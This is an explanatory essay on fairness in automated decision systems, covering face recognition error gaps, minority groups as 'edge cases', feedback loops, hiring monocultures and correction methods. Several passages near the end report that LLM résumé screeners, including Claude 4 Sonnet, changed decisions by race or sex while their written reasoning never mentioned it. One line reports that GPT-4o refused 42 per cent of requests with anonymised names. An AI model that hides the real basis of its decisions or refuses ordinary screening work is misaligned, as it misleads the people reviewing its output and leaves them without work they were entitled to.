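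A wrong decision about a tenancy can badly hurt either side. The landlord may lose months of rent, and a reliable tenant may lose a home and then face the same score when applying elsewhere. Since both have a stake in accurate predictions, calibration is a reasonable minimum. A record of rent paid is a fairly trustworthy label. But Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores contain more random error for minority applicants, so even calibrated scores may be too imprecise to identify the reliable ones. The screening company should therefore also estimate what share of reliable applicants landlords reject in each group. If the label is an eviction filing, the company will learn little from either test until it replaces that label.

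In a visa check, the honest traveller bears the delay and the public gets the benefit, so the argument from diabetes screening doesn't apply. Equal false positive rates are a good standard here. In the invented visa office, sorting by travel history met this standard, but sorting by nationality did not. Past refusals can't be used as the label, because they result from officers' own suspicion. A small gap in these rates may be tolerable if the check takes five minutes, but not if it delays a visa by weeks.

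Patrols are harder to judge because they can protect and burden the same residents. A false positive is also hard to identify, since a quiet shift may mean the forecast was wrong or that officers deterred a burglar. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would ask whether policing does a minority group more good than harm overall, given that its members are often the victims of the crimes that policing prevents. Hellman answers that a benefit to some members can't make up for unfairness to others. An exam that wrongly failed well-prepared men would still be unfair to them, even if less-prepared men then faced weaker competition for jobs.

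Police can respect both arguments by using two measures. They can compare burglary forecasts with a survey of victims to see whether each neighbourhood gets protection in line with its real risk. They can also count how often officers in each area stop people who have done nothing wrong. For drug offences, which victims don't report, no measure based on police records can show that the patrols are fair.

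## Why minority groups are not edge cases

A fairness measure can show that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another, but someone still has to decide whether to redesign the system or correct the mistakes one at a time. Engineers who think of the people affected as edge cases tend to correct the mistakes one at a time. Critics of this habit say that minority groups are not edge cases.

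### From unusual inputs to unusual people

In engineering, edge cases are unusual inputs, such as 29 February in a calendar or an empty box on a form. Programmers can't plan for all of them, so they build for common inputs and handle unusual ones as they turn up, by writing a patch or letting a member of staff step in. This is sensible if the unusual inputs are rare, unforeseeable and unlike each other.

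The term "edge case" can mislead even in ordinary software. A form that allows only ten letters for a first name rejects everyone called Christopher, a common name that is an exception only because of the designer's limit.

In 2015 the data scientist Hilary Mason wrote on Twitter that nobody would want to be "an edge case in this future we are building". The web designers Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher attacked the term in their book *Design for Real Life*. vasilis.nl's *Methods of crisis* (2017) quotes them as defining an edge case as "a difficult use case that I don't want to think about". They prefer "stress case", a situation that tests whether a design works in real life. According to *Identify “stress cases” and design with compassion* (2016), Meyer told an audience that calling someone's use of a product an edge case marginalises that person.

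One such case involved ThinkUp, a service that emailed people about their activity on social media. It told users to "Get a room!" with the person they interacted with most, and for one user that person was a stalker. The company deleted the line for everybody and lost almost nothing by doing so.

Meyer and Wachter-Boettcher were writing mainly about people in distress, which can be anyone. The case for extending their view to minority groups rests on five claims:

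1. A good average can hide bad results for a small group.
2. Those bad results are predictable.
3. People whom a system serves badly stop using it, so its makers have less data about them.
4. A system can be fair to each group and unfair to people who belong to two of them.
5. When many organisations use the same system, it turns away the same people everywhere.

The usual reasons for patching errors one by one don't apply when the errors are predictable and have a common cause. If the claims about lost data, combined traits and shared systems are right, the harm can also grow while people wait for patches.

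### What an average hides

Suppose a company screens 10,000 rental applicants, 500 of them from a minority group. It misjudges 20 per cent of the minority applicants and 2 per cent of everyone else, so its overall error rate is only 2.9 per cent. The company can afford one improvement.

| | Mistakes about 500 minority applicants | Mistakes about 9,500 others | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
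| Now | 100 (20%) | 190 (2%) | 2.9% |
| Halve the majority's error rate | 100 (20%) | 95 (1%) | 1.95% |
| Cut the minority's error rate to 1% | 5 (1%) | 190 (2%) | 1.95% |

Each improvement prevents 95 mistakes, so a manager who looks only at the overall rate has no reason to prefer either. If the company chooses the one that helps the majority, the minority's error rate will be twenty times the majority's instead of ten. Minority applicants, who are 5 per cent of the total, will then suffer just over half of the remaining mistakes. The company may also see the better average and decide that it needs fewer staff to handle complaints, although minority applicants depend on those staff.

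The two improvements prevent equally many mistakes, so anyone who gives the slightest weight to how evenly mistakes fall should choose the one that helps the minority. A utilitarian could still defend the manager's indifference, since every mistake counts the same. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) treat accuracy as a resource that a system distributes. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair arrangement does as much as possible for the worst-off group, and acknowledge the standard criticism that this is extremely averse to risk. Choosing between the two improvements doesn't require Rawls's principle, which makes a difference only when helping the minority would prevent fewer mistakes in total.

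### Face recognition and predictable errors

Face recognition is a good test of whether such errors are predictable. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a gap in error rates between groups can't result from different base rates of crime or from labels that reflect past prejudice.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while algorithms from East Asia did better on East Asian faces. Which faces are difficult to recognize therefore depends partly on who builds the software. The influential 2018 paper *Gender Shades* tested software on a related task, guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and found that it did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men.

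The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, runs the largest tests of face recognition. In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently for different groups. Its figures from March 2025 still show large gaps in false positives, where a system matches two different people. The best system wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Across the ten best systems, the rate for West Africans was on average 23 times that for Eastern Europeans, and the rate for women was 4.6 times that for men.

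NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives vary between groups even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is that the training data includes too few people from some groups. Missed matches vary less, and often come from bad photography, such as poor lighting on dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very tall traveller.

The exact ratios are uncertain because there are fewer photographs of narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, and some apparent false matches may be one person filed under two names. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. That estimate differs greatly from the ratios above, but both sides think there is a gap. Some companies have narrowed their gap over successive versions while others have let it widen, which suggests that developers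 can reduce it.

British police run about 25,000 searches a month for people who resemble a suspect, using about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. In 3,914 of the searches, the database had no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was wrong. With a higher threshold, two faces must look more alike before the software reports a match.

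| Match threshold | Correct person found, when in database | Wrong match, everyone | Wrong match, white women | Wrong match, Black men | Wrong match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A wrong match can make a suspect of someone in the custody database, usually someone of the same race and sex as the person police are searching for. The laboratory also calculated who would appear as the top wrong match if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of these matches, although they account for only about 1 per cent of arrests. The test database held equal numbers from each group, so Black women's share of wrong matches in the real database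 is probably smaller.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for every search, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. That figure doesn't separate the correct leads that police lost from the wrong ones they avoided. In laboratory tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven correct matches in every hundred, but the test pictures were clearer than most CCTV footage.

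With the threshold back down, the police relied on people to catch the errors. A trained operator looks at each possible match, then an investigator does. The Home Office says these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, and it has bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. But when the police inspectorate examined these searches, it found that some investigators didn't know a match was a lead, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays these findings from the Guardian.

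By November 2025 British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many innocent people they had questioned. The United States had at least nine known wrongful arrests involving face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. A human reviewer should have caught that mistake easily.

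A better algorithm won't prevent every such harm. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot shoplifters and installed it mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Even software with equal error rates across racial groups would have exposed those neighbourhoods to more false accusations, because Rite Aid scanned more people there.

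### People who leave take their data with them

Hashimoto and colleagues consider a service that people are free to abandon, such as speech recognition. Their model repeats three steps:

1. The company trains the system to make as few errors as possible on its current users.
2. Some users leave, and the worse the system serves a group, the more of its members go.
3. New users arrive, and the company trains the system again on whoever is there.

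In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves each round equals its error rate. The group stops shrinking or growing when departures equal arrivals:

group size × error rate = new users per round

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups sign up every round, and the error rates stay at 20 and 2 per cent. The badly served group settles at 5,000 users and the other at 50,000. Although equal numbers signed up, the badly served group now supplies only 9 per cent of the data. If the company trains for the lowest overall error, it will pay even less attention to that group, and that group's error rate is likely to rise.

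Chance can start the process. In one simulation, two groups began with the same number of users and similarly high accuracy. Small random differences left one group slightly smaller, and each retraining favoured the larger group a little more. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people. They built text-prediction systems from tweets in African-American English and standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They then asked 1,000 online workers to type tweets in one dialect or the other and say whether they would keep using the system. When African-American English was in the minority, training that gave more weight to badly predicted text raised the share who said they would stay from 70 to 85 per cent. This shows that quality affects people's stated willingness to stay, but the researchers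 simulated the later rounds and did not observe a group leaving a real product.

The claim about shrinking data depends on people being able to leave, so it is sound for services they choose but only sometimes relevant to systems that others use on them. A job seeker may give up on a platform that keeps rejecting her, and a traveller may stop applying for visas to a country that is slow to grant them. But a tenant has to live somewhere, and nobody can withdraw from a police database.

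Applying a fairness measure in each round may not stop a group from shrinking. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) uses a similar model to study how group sizes change over time under different fairness measures.

### Fair to each group, unfair to the combination

A system can treat each racial group equally and each sex equally while treating some combinations of race and sex very badly. In this invented example, an employer has 400 equally qualified applicants:

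| Applicants interviewed | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Both groups and both sexes have a selection rate of 50 per cent. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find no disparity, although a woman in group A is a quarter as likely to be selected as a man in group A. Michael Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party.

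In the British face recognition test, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 5.5 per cent for Black people and 3.8 per cent for women. But it was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, a difference that can't be seen in either of the first two figures.

Companies that correct for one trait at a time can still leave a model unfair to people with particular combinations of traits. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up that found this to be common in practice. Models corrected with several standard methods passed the fairness test for each trait but were still substantially unfair to groups defined by a combination of traits.

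Ten yes-or-no traits combine to make 1,024 groups, so a company with 10,000 applicants has fewer than ten people per group on average. Checking every group separately soon becomes impractical as traits are added, but Kearns and colleagues show that an auditor can treat the problem as prediction. If a second model can use people's traits to predict the system's decisions better than chance, the rule it has found describes a group that the system treats differently. This search is very hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine learning methods often succeed.

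A designer who sets aside every small group as an exception can end up setting aside most of the population. Suppose there are ten traits, each shared by 10 per cent of people, and that having one is unrelated to having another. The share of people with none of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. The other 65 per cent belong to at least one small group.

### When every employer uses the same system

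An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but this helps much less if the other employers use the same software. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 20 per cent of capable applicants from a minority group, and a capable applicant from that group applies to five employers. If they use five different systems that make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all of them reject her is 1 in 3,125. If they all use one system that scores her the same way every time, the chance is 1 in 5, even though each employer's error rate is 20 per cent in both cases.

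Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan discuss the danger of many employers using the same algorithm in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole crop if every farm grows the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes Kyle Behm, whom employers repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

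In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues hypothesize that different systems will agree more often on whom to reject if they share components, such as training data or the large general-purpose model underneath. Many vendors can now build résumé screeners on the same few language models, so an employer who switches vendors may not get an independent assessment of applicants.

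It is less clear how often this harms anyone. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same résumé-screening service. But one service can run a different model for each client. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined data from pymetrics, a supplier of hiring software, and found 42 models in use for jobs at more than one company. Very few applicants had applied to more than one employer using the same model, so the effect in that dataset was small. The effect could be larger if thousands of employers use the same language model.

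A defender of shared software can also point out that the number of jobs is fixed. If 200 people apply for 100 jobs, 100 of them will go without, whether or not the employers share a system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* therefore looks at which candidates get the jobs. If the shared system is accurate, those left out will mostly be the weaker candidates. This is a good reply to the claim that sharing is harmful in itself. Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel still think that shutting the same people out everywhere can be unfair even when overall accuracy is high, because some of them will have been rejected by mistake. When the mistakes fall mainly on one group, sharing a system makes its members more likely to be rejected by every employer and have no job at all.

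When employers share a vendor, it also makes more sense to fix the problem at the vendor. Behm would have had to appeal to each employer separately, but one change by the vendor could have helped him and everyone like him.

### Limited money and small samples

Companies can't afford to fix everything. In the rental example, the two improvements prevented the same number of mistakes, so the choice was easy. But suppose data about the minority is expensive to collect, and the same money would prevent either 95 mistakes about the majority or 30 about the minority. Choosing the minority would leave 65 more people facing a mistake. Someone who cares about equality might still choose it, but a company that chose the majority wouldn't necessarily be careless or prejudiced.

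Handling exceptions also costs money. If each of the 100 wrongly assessed minority applicants appeals and each appeal takes an hour, the company will spend 100 hours on appeals, then another 100 for the next 10,000 applicants. A redesign is mostly a one-time expense. Some redesigns are also cheap, as when researchers replaced the cost label in the American health software with one they built from existing records.

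Meyer and Wachter-Boettcher argue that designing for the neglected 10 per cent improves a product for many other people. This was true of ThinkUp's joke, which few users liked anyway, but not obviously of the police threshold, where reducing the bias also lost the police some leads. An organisation that says it can't afford to correct a bias should therefore state what the correction would cost, how many mistakes it would prevent and who would benefit.

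Small groups also make error rates hard to estimate. The British test of the custody database included only 60 Black women. Their false positive rate was 9.9 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 5 to 15 per cent. Even the lower figure is far above the rate for Black men, so the gap is real. But Wilding and Boffey's claim that the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women is much less certain. The rate for white women was about 0.1 per cent, so one or two more wrong matches could have greatly changed the ratio.

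A small test that finds no gap between groups doesn't show that there is none. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), volunteers walked past cameras that compared them with a list of wanted people. At a threshold of 55, only three of the 401 volunteers set off a false alert, even when the list was ten times longer than a realistic one. The laboratory judged the system equitable at that setting, partly because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant, but with only three alerts, hardly any difference could have been significant. If none of 60 people in a group sets off a false alert, that result alone can't rule out a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. At a threshold of 50, there were enough alerts to reveal a significant difference, and the laboratory judged the system inequitable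 with a list of 18,000 faces.

A shaky estimate is a reason to test more people from the group. The laboratory did something similar by using about 30,000 photographs for each combination of race and sex, which included far more Black women than a random sample of custody records would have. The objection is stronger when a company wants to improve its predictions but the data it needs don't exist, as when credit scores are noisy because people have little credit history. Even then, the company can rely less on the score.

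### Groups that nobody has listed

Left-handed people, people with one name and people who moved house last month could all face higher error rates in some system. Critics could name endless groups like these, and no company can study them all, so it may seem arbitrary to insist on studying a few.

Protected groups are a reasonable place to begin. Legislators listed race, sex and disability because people had long suffered discrimination on those grounds, and an error in one more system adds to that disadvantage. Left-handed people, by contrast, rarely face the same obstacle when they look for work, a home and a visa.

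People outside the recognised categories may fare worst, because no law mentions them and no campaign group speaks for them. A licensing office once refused driving licences to twins because its software couldn't tell their photographs apart. The developers presumably overlooked twins rather than intending to exclude them. The British custody test happened to include a pair of identical twins. The software being tested never mistook one for the other, and the laboratory left comparisons between them out of its false positive figures. That was reasonable for one pair in a test of race, sex and age, but it shows how easily an unusual group can be left out of the statistics.

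Complaints can help identify such groups. Mozilla's *Discrimination related to "edge cases"* describes how Facebook's software flagged posts by Nigerian activists in 2020. They were protesting against a police unit called the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, or SARS, and the software associated the acronym with false claims about Covid-19. A company checking a list of protected traits wouldn't have predicted this, but once several activists had complained, anyone who compared the complaints could have seen that they had the same cause. A company that handles every appeal separately and keeps no count will miss this kind of pattern.

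### Treating people as individuals

Using a different threshold for each race is open to the serious objection that it treats people as representatives of a group, when each of them wants to be assessed on her own merits. American law forbids the practice in employment tests. The objection has little force against a correction that applies one rule to everyone. The police raised the match threshold for all searches, and the American researchers predicted illness instead of cost for all patients. They needed information about groups to find the problem, but nobody had to look up a person's race to make a decision. Leaving the error alone also fails to treat people as individuals. A Black woman in the custody database runs a higher risk of a wrong match because of how the software handles faces like hers, whatever she has done.

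Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, argues that disabled people vary so much that averages describe them badly. A timed typing test may underrate one applicant because she types with one hand and another because he uses a screen reader. Correcting the average error for "disabled applicants" would help one of them too much and the other too little. Each needs an individual adjustment, such as extra time or a different test.

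This shows that a good system can't consist only of general rules, but it doesn't justify waiting for people to fail. An employer can ask every applicant beforehand whether she needs an adjustment and let someone with authority arrange it. An applicant is much worse off if she must first be rejected, find out why and then appeal. Adjustments made before the decision are part of the system's design, even though they differ from person to person.

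### When to redesign and when to make an exception

These objections show that not every error affecting a minority calls for a redesign, but they don't refute a narrower claim. If an identifiable group suffers a serious error more often than other people, and the error keeps recurring for the same reason, the organisation should fix the cause or explain, with figures, why it won't. Sometimes it will have a good explanation. For example, when base rates differ between groups, it may be unable to remove one gap without opening another.

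By this standard, the police chiefs couldn't rely on their officers' vigilance to address the 2024 findings. They knew which groups the software misidentified and at what settings. They could have kept the higher threshold, run fewer searches or replaced the algorithm sooner, and if they thought the lost leads mattered more, they could have published the evidence. The twins at the licensing office needed only an official who could look at their birth certificates and overrule the computer. If ten applicants from a small town have trouble with a screening system, the company may not be able to tell a pattern from bad luck. It should still correct those ten decisions, record what went wrong, and check whether the next applicant from the town has the same problem.

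## Which corrections work

Fixes that make exceptions for individual cases all depend on somebody noticing the mistake. For example, an official can overrule an automated refusal of a pair of twins only if the twins know about it and complain. Systematic fixes don't depend on this, but they can address the wrong cause or stop working when conditions change.

### Appeals, overrides and patches

Organisations can correct single decisions in several ways. Colorado's new law will let people request human review of an unfavourable result. Doctors at the American hospital could enrol patients the software had not picked. Amazon's engineers patched their hiring model to ignore the word "women's".

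Appeals can correct errors about one person, such as a stranger's debt in their file, but they are much worse at catching errors that affect a group. Suppose a screening system wrongly rejects 100 reliable tenants. If 60 of them learn that a score played a part, a third of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed, only ten rejections are overturned, and by then the landlord may have let the flats to other people.

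Some people never learn that software made a decision about them. A tenant doesn't find out which advertisements it didn't show her. Even an applicant who gets a rejection letter sees only her own result, so she can't tell whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

A complaint also has to reach somebody who can act on it. New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023, but when state auditors made test complaints about such software to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

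Staff who review every case can help people who would never complain. But reviewers tend to follow biased recommendations, and a model's explanations may not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter checking those decisions one by one would have had no reason to suspect bias.

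The American health study allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Doctors' choices corrected very little of the software's bias, while changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients.

### Finding the cause of a group's errors

Most systematic methods treat the label as correct, so a developer should first check it against a second measure.

If the label is sound, the next question is why the model predicts it less well for one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

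| Source of error | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | There are so few examples that another sample would have produced a different model | Collect more examples |
| Bias, in the statistical sense | The model is too simple to fit the group | Use a more flexible model |
| Noise | The recorded facts don't predict the outcome well in this group | Record new facts |

As the number of examples n grows, a group's error usually falls along a curve:

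error = δ + α × n^(−β)

Here α and β set how fast the error falls as the developer collects more data, and δ is the floor that remains however much is collected. In an invented case, α is 1, β is 0.5 and the floor is 5 per cent for every group. A majority with 10,000 examples has an error rate of 6 per cent, and a minority with 100 examples has 15 per cent. Collecting another 2,400 examples from the minority cuts its rate to 7 per cent. But if the minority's floor is 12 per cent, because the recorded facts are less informative about its members, the same extra examples cut its rate only from 22 to 14 per cent.

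Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data on a model that used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records shrank the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40 per cent. They estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four percentage points in false negative rates and about eight in false positive rates.

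They then looked for the people on whom the model did worst. Among managers and executives, it missed 41 per cent of high-earning women and 16 per cent of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54 per cent of high-earning women and 46 per cent of high-earning men. "Manager" may cover a wider range of jobs for women than for men, in which case finer job categories would help, though the researchers didn't test this. In their early trials, training a separate model for each sex raised the error rates of both groups, since each model had fewer examples to learn from.

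### Changing how the model learns

A developer who can't get better data can reweight the existing data, changing how much each example counts. Suppose the training data contains 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B have the outcome. The developer gives a weight of 0.83 to each person in group A with the outcome and 1.25 to each person without it, and reverses these weights in group B. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50 per cent, which makes group membership less useful for predicting the outcome.

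Developers can also train a model under a fairness constraint. They choose a measure, such as the false negative rate, and limit how much it may differ between groups. The program trains a model, measures the difference, raises the penalty for the errors that cause it, and repeats these steps until the difference is within the limit.

A third method ignores gaps between groups and minimises the error of whichever group has the highest. In each round of training, the program gives that group more weight. Sagawa and colleagues found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that this fails in large neural networks unless developers take an extra precaution. Such a network can memorise its training examples, which leaves almost no errors to correct in any group, but it still does badly on new examples from the worst group.

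The precaution is to stop training early or to penalise complicated models, which is known as regularisation. With early stopping, the method greatly improved accuracy on new examples from the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | Minimising the worst group's error |
|---|---|---|
| Telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities | 25.0% | 88.3% |
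| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Models trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts, such as treating water in the background as a sign of a waterbird, and so misclassified waterbirds photographed on land. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that reweighting also needs strong regularisation in large models, and that on some tasks a bigger model can still do worse on the group for which it is least accurate.

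These gains are impressive, but the labels were reliable and the developers knew which group every training example belonged to. Landlords' and police records seldom have reliable labels or identify each person's group.

### Correcting scores group by group

The tenant-screening company that gave everyone in group B a score of 30 had calibrated scores, yet it treated the reliable members of that group badly. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a remedy called multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap. Their method is a loop:

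1. Start with any set of scores.
2. Search the list for a group in which people with a certain score have the outcome noticeably more or less often than the score implies.
3. Move those people's scores towards the observed rate.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Suppose that half of group B have always paid on time. Only 10 per cent of them later fall behind, so a program that uses payment history lowers their scores from 30 to 10. Half of the others fall behind, so their scores rise from 30 to 50. The landlord, who rejects anyone above 25, now accepts half of group B, the same share as in group A.

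Each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks, so the loop must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it barely reduces accuracy. The amount of data it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so checking a million groups instead of a thousand only doubles that part of the requirement. However, the search can take far longer, and every group must exceed a minimum size.

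Multicalibration can't find reliable tenants if nothing in their files distinguishes them. It also leaves false positive rates unequal when base rates differ, and its inventors say it does not address unfair data. It suits cases like their example of a genetics company predicting Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. The company should predict the disease accurately for them without ignoring their ancestry or relying on it alone.

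### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Suppose an employer's model selects 40 per cent of group A and 28 per cent of group B for interview. The employer trains 200 more models from different random starting points and finds one that is equally accurate but selects 37 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B. Switching to that model raises the ratio between the groups' selection rates from 70 to 84 per cent, above the 80 per cent threshold of the four-fifths rule.

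*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a company can almost always find a less discriminatory model with some effort, although finding the least discriminatory one is hard. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that no known method can guarantee an efficient search in every case, but they think this will rarely matter in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some also had smaller gaps between groups on new data, sometimes with no tradeoff.

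The new data are essential because the best of 200 models will have done well partly by luck, and the gap may widen again with the next applicants. Laufer and colleagues give an absurd example of a rule that selects exactly those people in the old file who succeeded, and everybody in the new file. It is perfectly accurate on the old file and shows no disparity on the new one, but it is useless. They conclude that a court can't judge a proposed alternative by its figures alone. It must ask whether the model could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and it should be suspicious of a model much more complicated than the original.

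This kind of search is cheap because it uses data the company already has, but it won't repair a label that records prejudice.

### Prompts, hidden names and edits inside language models

An employer that rents a commercial language model can't retrain it, so it usually tries to prevent bias by giving the model written instructions. Karvonen and Marks tested four, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and all of them worked in a simple test. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for the model Mistral Small grew from 2 percentage points to 11 in favour of interviewing Black candidates.

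Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o showed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta's culture and the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the employer wanted only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference, although the researchers had suspected them of causing the gaps.

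Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model texts about people of different races or sexes, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the groups along that direction.
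4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its internal numbers, v, to the midpoint and leave everything else alone.

The edited numbers are v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the résumé's original numbers, u is the unit vector along the direction, v·u is the résumé's position along it, and b is the position every résumé is moved to. If men average −1 and women average 3, every applicant ends up at the midpoint, 1.

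The edit usually cut the gap to less than one point and always to less than 2.5. Although the researchers had built the edit from unrelated texts, it also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's inner workings, so vendors and users of open models can use it. The study compared only Black and White candidates, and men and women.

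Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested remedies that any employer could use. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and asked five models to rate them out of 10 under men's and women's names. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When the researchers told the models to ignore name and sex, the gap was 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance.

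Removing the names almost eliminated the effect, but the men's and women's résumés were otherwise identical. Real résumés usually contain other clues to gender, so removing names may work less well on them. Replacing the name with a privacy marker also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 per cent of those requests.

An employer should test a correction in the exact set-up it will use, and test it again whenever it changes the instructions or the model.

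### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam made an unusual effort to build a fair model for predicting which welfare applications needed investigation, then tested it on real applicants. The city wanted to use the model, called Smart Check, to investigate fewer people, find more genuine problems among them, avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

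Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which stated sex or ethnic background. The model learned from past investigations, so it could pick up the investigators' biases, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

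The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was slightly biased against Dutch applicants when measured by precision, but biased against non-Dutch applicants on every other measure. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

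Before using the model, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and staff checked the results without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged. The city then reweighted the training data, giving people with Western nationalities more weight among cases worth investigating and less among the other cases, and doing the reverse for people with non-Western nationalities. The gap between nationalities nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

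The city wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and assessed applications better than staff did. The Pulitzer Center says officials had followed emerging best practice and invested a vast amount of time and money.

From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22 per cent more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. Lighthouse Reports calls the model "both biased and ineffective". The city ended the pilot in November 2023 and abandoned the project the following autumn.

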